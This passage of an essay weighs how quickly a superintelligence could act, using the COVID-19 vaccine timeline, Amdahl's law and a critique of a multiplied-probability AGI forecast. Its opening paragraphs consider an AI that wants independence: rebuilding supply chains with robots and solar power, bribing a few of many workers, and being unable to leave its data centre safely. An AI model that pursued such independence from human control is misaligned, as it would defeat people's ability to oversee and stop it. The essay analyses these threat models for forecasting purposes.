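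One sceptic had objected that the power grid would fail within days. The sceptic then realised that the solar panels didn't need the grid, and accepted that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, though slowly. The remaining disagreement is about how long that would take. If an AI needs years to become independent, people have longer to notice and respond. Safeguards inside its data centre are also more useful, because it can't safely leave.

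The thought experiment depends heavily on the robots, whose number grows only if the average robot helps to build more than one replacement before it breaks beyond repair. Nobody has shown that robots could do this with scavenged parts. If they couldn't, the AI would run out of working robots long before it ran out of solar panels.

The protection that comes from an AI needing human cooperation also depends on how many people would have to refuse. If 100,000 electricians could do a job and one in a thousand would do it for a large bribe, the AI has 100 to choose from. But a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a refusal by ASML would be much harder to get around. People may also remove this constraint themselves. Companies that expect to profit from automated mines and factories have a reason to build them, and an AI that wanted independence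 would only have to wait for them to do it.

### The first COVID-19 vaccines

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. On 11 December, 335 days later, US regulators authorised their first vaccine against it, which Pfizer and BioNTech had developed. They authorised Moderna's on 18 December, after 342 days, and the dates of the main stages in its development are public.

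| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 11–13 January | 2 | Choosing the genetic sequence for the vaccine |
| Manufacture of the first doses | 13 January–16 March | 63 | Making, checking and shipping them, and getting permission for a trial |
| Early trials | 16 March–27 July | 133 | Checking safety, choosing a dose, preparing the large trial |
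| Large trial | 27 July–30 November | 126 | Recruiting 30,000 people, giving two doses, waiting for infections |
| Review | 30 November–18 December | 18 | The regulator's analysis and a public meeting of its advisers |

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part matters. If thinking takes a fraction *f* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes

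1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. However large *s* is, the result never exceeds 1/(1 − *f*). For Moderna's vaccine, design took 2 of 342 days, so *f* is about 0.006, and instant design would have made the project only 0.6% faster. The vaccine would have arrived on 16 December instead of 18 December.

The sceptics' arithmetic is correct, but it counts only two days as thinking. People also had to plan the trials, analyse the results and agree on what to do next. If such work took a fifth of the time, doing it instantly would have made the project up to 1.25 times as fast. The possible speedup also depends on when we start counting. Moderna could choose a sequence in two days because scientists had already learned, from the related MERS virus, how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognise. That research took years, and a superintelligence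 might have shortened it.

Vaccines usually take about ten years to develop, and the record before 2020 was four years, for the mumps vaccine licensed in the US in 1967. In 2020 governments paid companies to manufacture doses of Covid-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, and companies began preparing each stage before the previous one had finished. US regulators also agreed to an emergency authorisation once half of the trial participants had been followed for two months after their last dose, whereas they wanted at least six months of data for a full licence. Most of the usual decade was therefore not due to biology, and people removed those delays without help from AI.

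This example also supports both sides. Constraints that had looked fixed for decades disappeared within months, but they did so because a pandemic was killing thousands of people a day and governments, companies and volunteers all wanted the same thing. A superintelligence with a drug for a less frightening disease might not get the same cooperation, however good its plan was.

### What a better planner could have saved

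Amdahl's law assumes the rest of the job is fixed, but several of Moderna's other stages could have been shorter. The company had made its first batch by 7 February, 25 days after choosing the design. The early trials took more than four months, although each volunteer's two doses were only 28 days apart.

A bigger trial would also have collected infections faster. Moderna's final analysis included 196 infections, of which 185 were among the roughly 15,000 people who received a placebo. If 0.6% of a group that size catches the disease each month, there are about 90 infections a month. A placebo group four times as large would have about 360, so it would reach the same total in about two weeks instead of two months. The limit would then be the two months needed for safety data, which extra volunteers don't shorten.

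Some of the delay came from decisions about what the trials should show. Moderna slowed recruitment in September to include more people from minority groups. Pfizer planned to look at its results after 32 infections but dropped that plan after talks with the regulator. By the time it looked in November, there were 94 infections. A superintelligence might have recruited a more varied group from the start, but it couldn't have decided for the regulator how much evidence was enough.

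Planning might have saved 157 days without lowering the standard of proof, compared with two days from instant design. In a rough schedule, design takes 2 days, the first doses take 25, and a small trial with two doses and a fortnight's observation takes 42. The large trial needs 14 days to enrol half of the volunteers, 28 between doses and 60 for safety data. With 14 days for review, the total is 185 days, or about six months. This schedule also requires tens of thousands of doses and a network of clinics by 20 March, and enough infections among the volunteers. Some of this was beyond anyone's control, and the rest would have required money and permission when many governments had barely reacted to the virus.

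Amodei writes that the COVID-19 vaccines won approval in nine months but arguably should have taken about two. His nine months match the time from Moderna's first injection, on 16 March 2020, to authorisation. Moderna's large trial counted infections only from 14 days after the second dose, or 42 days after the first. Even if that trial had started on the first day, a two-month schedule would have left less than three weeks to count infections and review the results, so approval would have required a different kind of proof.

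One possibility is a human challenge trial, in which researchers give volunteers either a vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately expose them to the virus instead of waiting for chance infections. A British study in 2021 exposed 34 volunteers, all unvaccinated, and 18 became infected. At that rate, a trial with 50 people in each group would show an unmistakable difference within weeks, with about 26 infections expected in the placebo group and one or two in the group given a vaccine as good as Moderna's.

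But challenge trials also take preparation, because someone has to grow the virus to medical standards and find a dose that infects people without making them seriously ill. The British team announced its plans in October 2020 and exposed its first volunteer in March 2021. An earlier start might have made such a trial possible in the summer of 2020, and tens of thousands of people had offered to take part. Regulators would have had to accept the risk to volunteers when there was no reliable treatment. The British volunteers were also healthy and aged 18 to 30, so a similar trial couldn't show that a vaccine protects people in their eighties. And 50 vaccinated people are far too few to reveal a rare side effect. If regulators had insisted on two months of safety data from thousands of people, a challenge trial would have cut little time from the 185-day schedule.

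### Ten steps multiplied together

Some people argue against a forecast by listing the steps it requires and multiplying their probabilities. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, does this for "transformative AGI", an AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. The paper is about whether anyone will build such an AI by 2043, but someone could use the same method to argue that a superintelligence won't cure a disease by a given date.

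| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't | 90% |
| Wars don't | 70% |
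| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The same paper gives a probability of 41% by 2100, so its argument is against the earlier date. Its criterion is also strict, since an AI that outperformed every expert at mathematics, law and programming wouldn't count if robots were still too expensive to do physical work.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct if the goal needs every step and each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that several steps tend to succeed together. For example, cheaper AI would encourage companies to make more chips. The reply was that the figures already account for this, and that the estimate for chips would be much lower than 46% if it weren't conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

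That is the right way to do the calculation, but such estimates are hard to make. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that war would derail progress at 30%, largely because Taiwan makes so many of the world's advanced chips. A critic pointed out that if chip production had already grown enormously, Taiwan would probably matter less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that they might have relied too much on where the factories are now.

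Small errors of this kind compound over ten steps. The ten estimates have a geometric mean of about 58%. Ten steps of 80% would give a product of 11%, and ten of 90% would give 35%. People also make the opposite mistake of believing a detailed story without noticing how many things have to go right. Multiplying at least makes a forecaster write down each assumption, so that others can challenge it.

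The method can also leave out other routes to the goal. A critique in the same discussion called the argument "unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning that it requires too many things to happen together. Success in one area can make up for weakness in another, as when very efficient software reduces the need for cheap chips. If five independent quantities each have an even chance of being above average, there is a 1 in 32 chance that all five are, but a 1 in 2 chance that their total is above average. The critic later conceded that the paper's cost estimate does allow for software more efficient than the brain.

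Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had used conditional probabilities. This answers the objection about steps that succeed together, but not the objection about other routes. If the goal can be reached without a step, that step shouldn't be in the product. Another critic pointed out that the list includes five disasters that could stop progress but no lucky events that could restore it, and suggested an international race to build AI, a scientific breakthrough by an expensive early AI, and an investment boom. Giving each a 5% chance of putting progress back on track raises the final figure from 0.4% to about 14%, and even 1% each raises it to about 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that including such events would be very reasonable.

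The COVID-19 vaccines show how much other routes can matter. Suppose that in January 2020 each vaccine candidate had a 30% chance of authorisation within a year. The US government backed six main candidates, and if their outcomes had been independent, the probability of at least one success would have been 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. They weren't independent, because all six targeted the spike protein and might all have failed if it had been a poor choice. A good estimate would multiply the probabilities of the steps that every candidate shared and then allow for several attempts at the rest.

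### The ten steps in late 2026

By December 2026, some of the paper's estimates looked much too low, because the steps that depend mainly on software and investment had gone better than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. They had estimated that a human-level AI would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour to run in 2023, so the cost had to fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 to reach $25 an hour. If the price of AI for a given task keeps halving roughly every six months, that would take between six and a half and eight and a half years from 2023. A single task is easier than a whole job, so this doesn't show that human-level AI will cost $25 an hour by the early 2030s, but if the halving continues, the paper's 16% chance of reaching that cost by 2043 looks very pessimistic.

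The starting figure, which came from an estimate of how much computing the brain does, was also doubtful. According to the critique in the online discussion, AI already matched people at many visual tasks with perhaps a millionth of the computing the estimate implied.

Chip production has also grown quickly. The paper's baseline for Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, was about $16 billion a year in data-centre revenue. Nvidia earned more than three times that from data centres in the quarter that ended in October 2025. However, this revenue grew faster than the number of chips because prices also rose, and new data centres now have to wait for grid connections and memory chips.

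The evidence on algorithms is more mixed. AI systems have solved famous problems in mathematics, where computers can check proofs, but few jobs give such clear feedback. Success in mathematics therefore doesn't show that AI systems can learn nearly every job with the same methods.

Learning in the physical world has been slower. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that a company can't train an AI swimming instructor by letting thousands of copies practise on children. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but general-purpose robots still can't do most manual jobs.

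If the steps for algorithms, learning, cost and chips each had a 90% probability and the other six estimates stayed the same, the product would rise from 0.4% to about 15%. Most of the remaining doubt would then come from robots, regulation and war.
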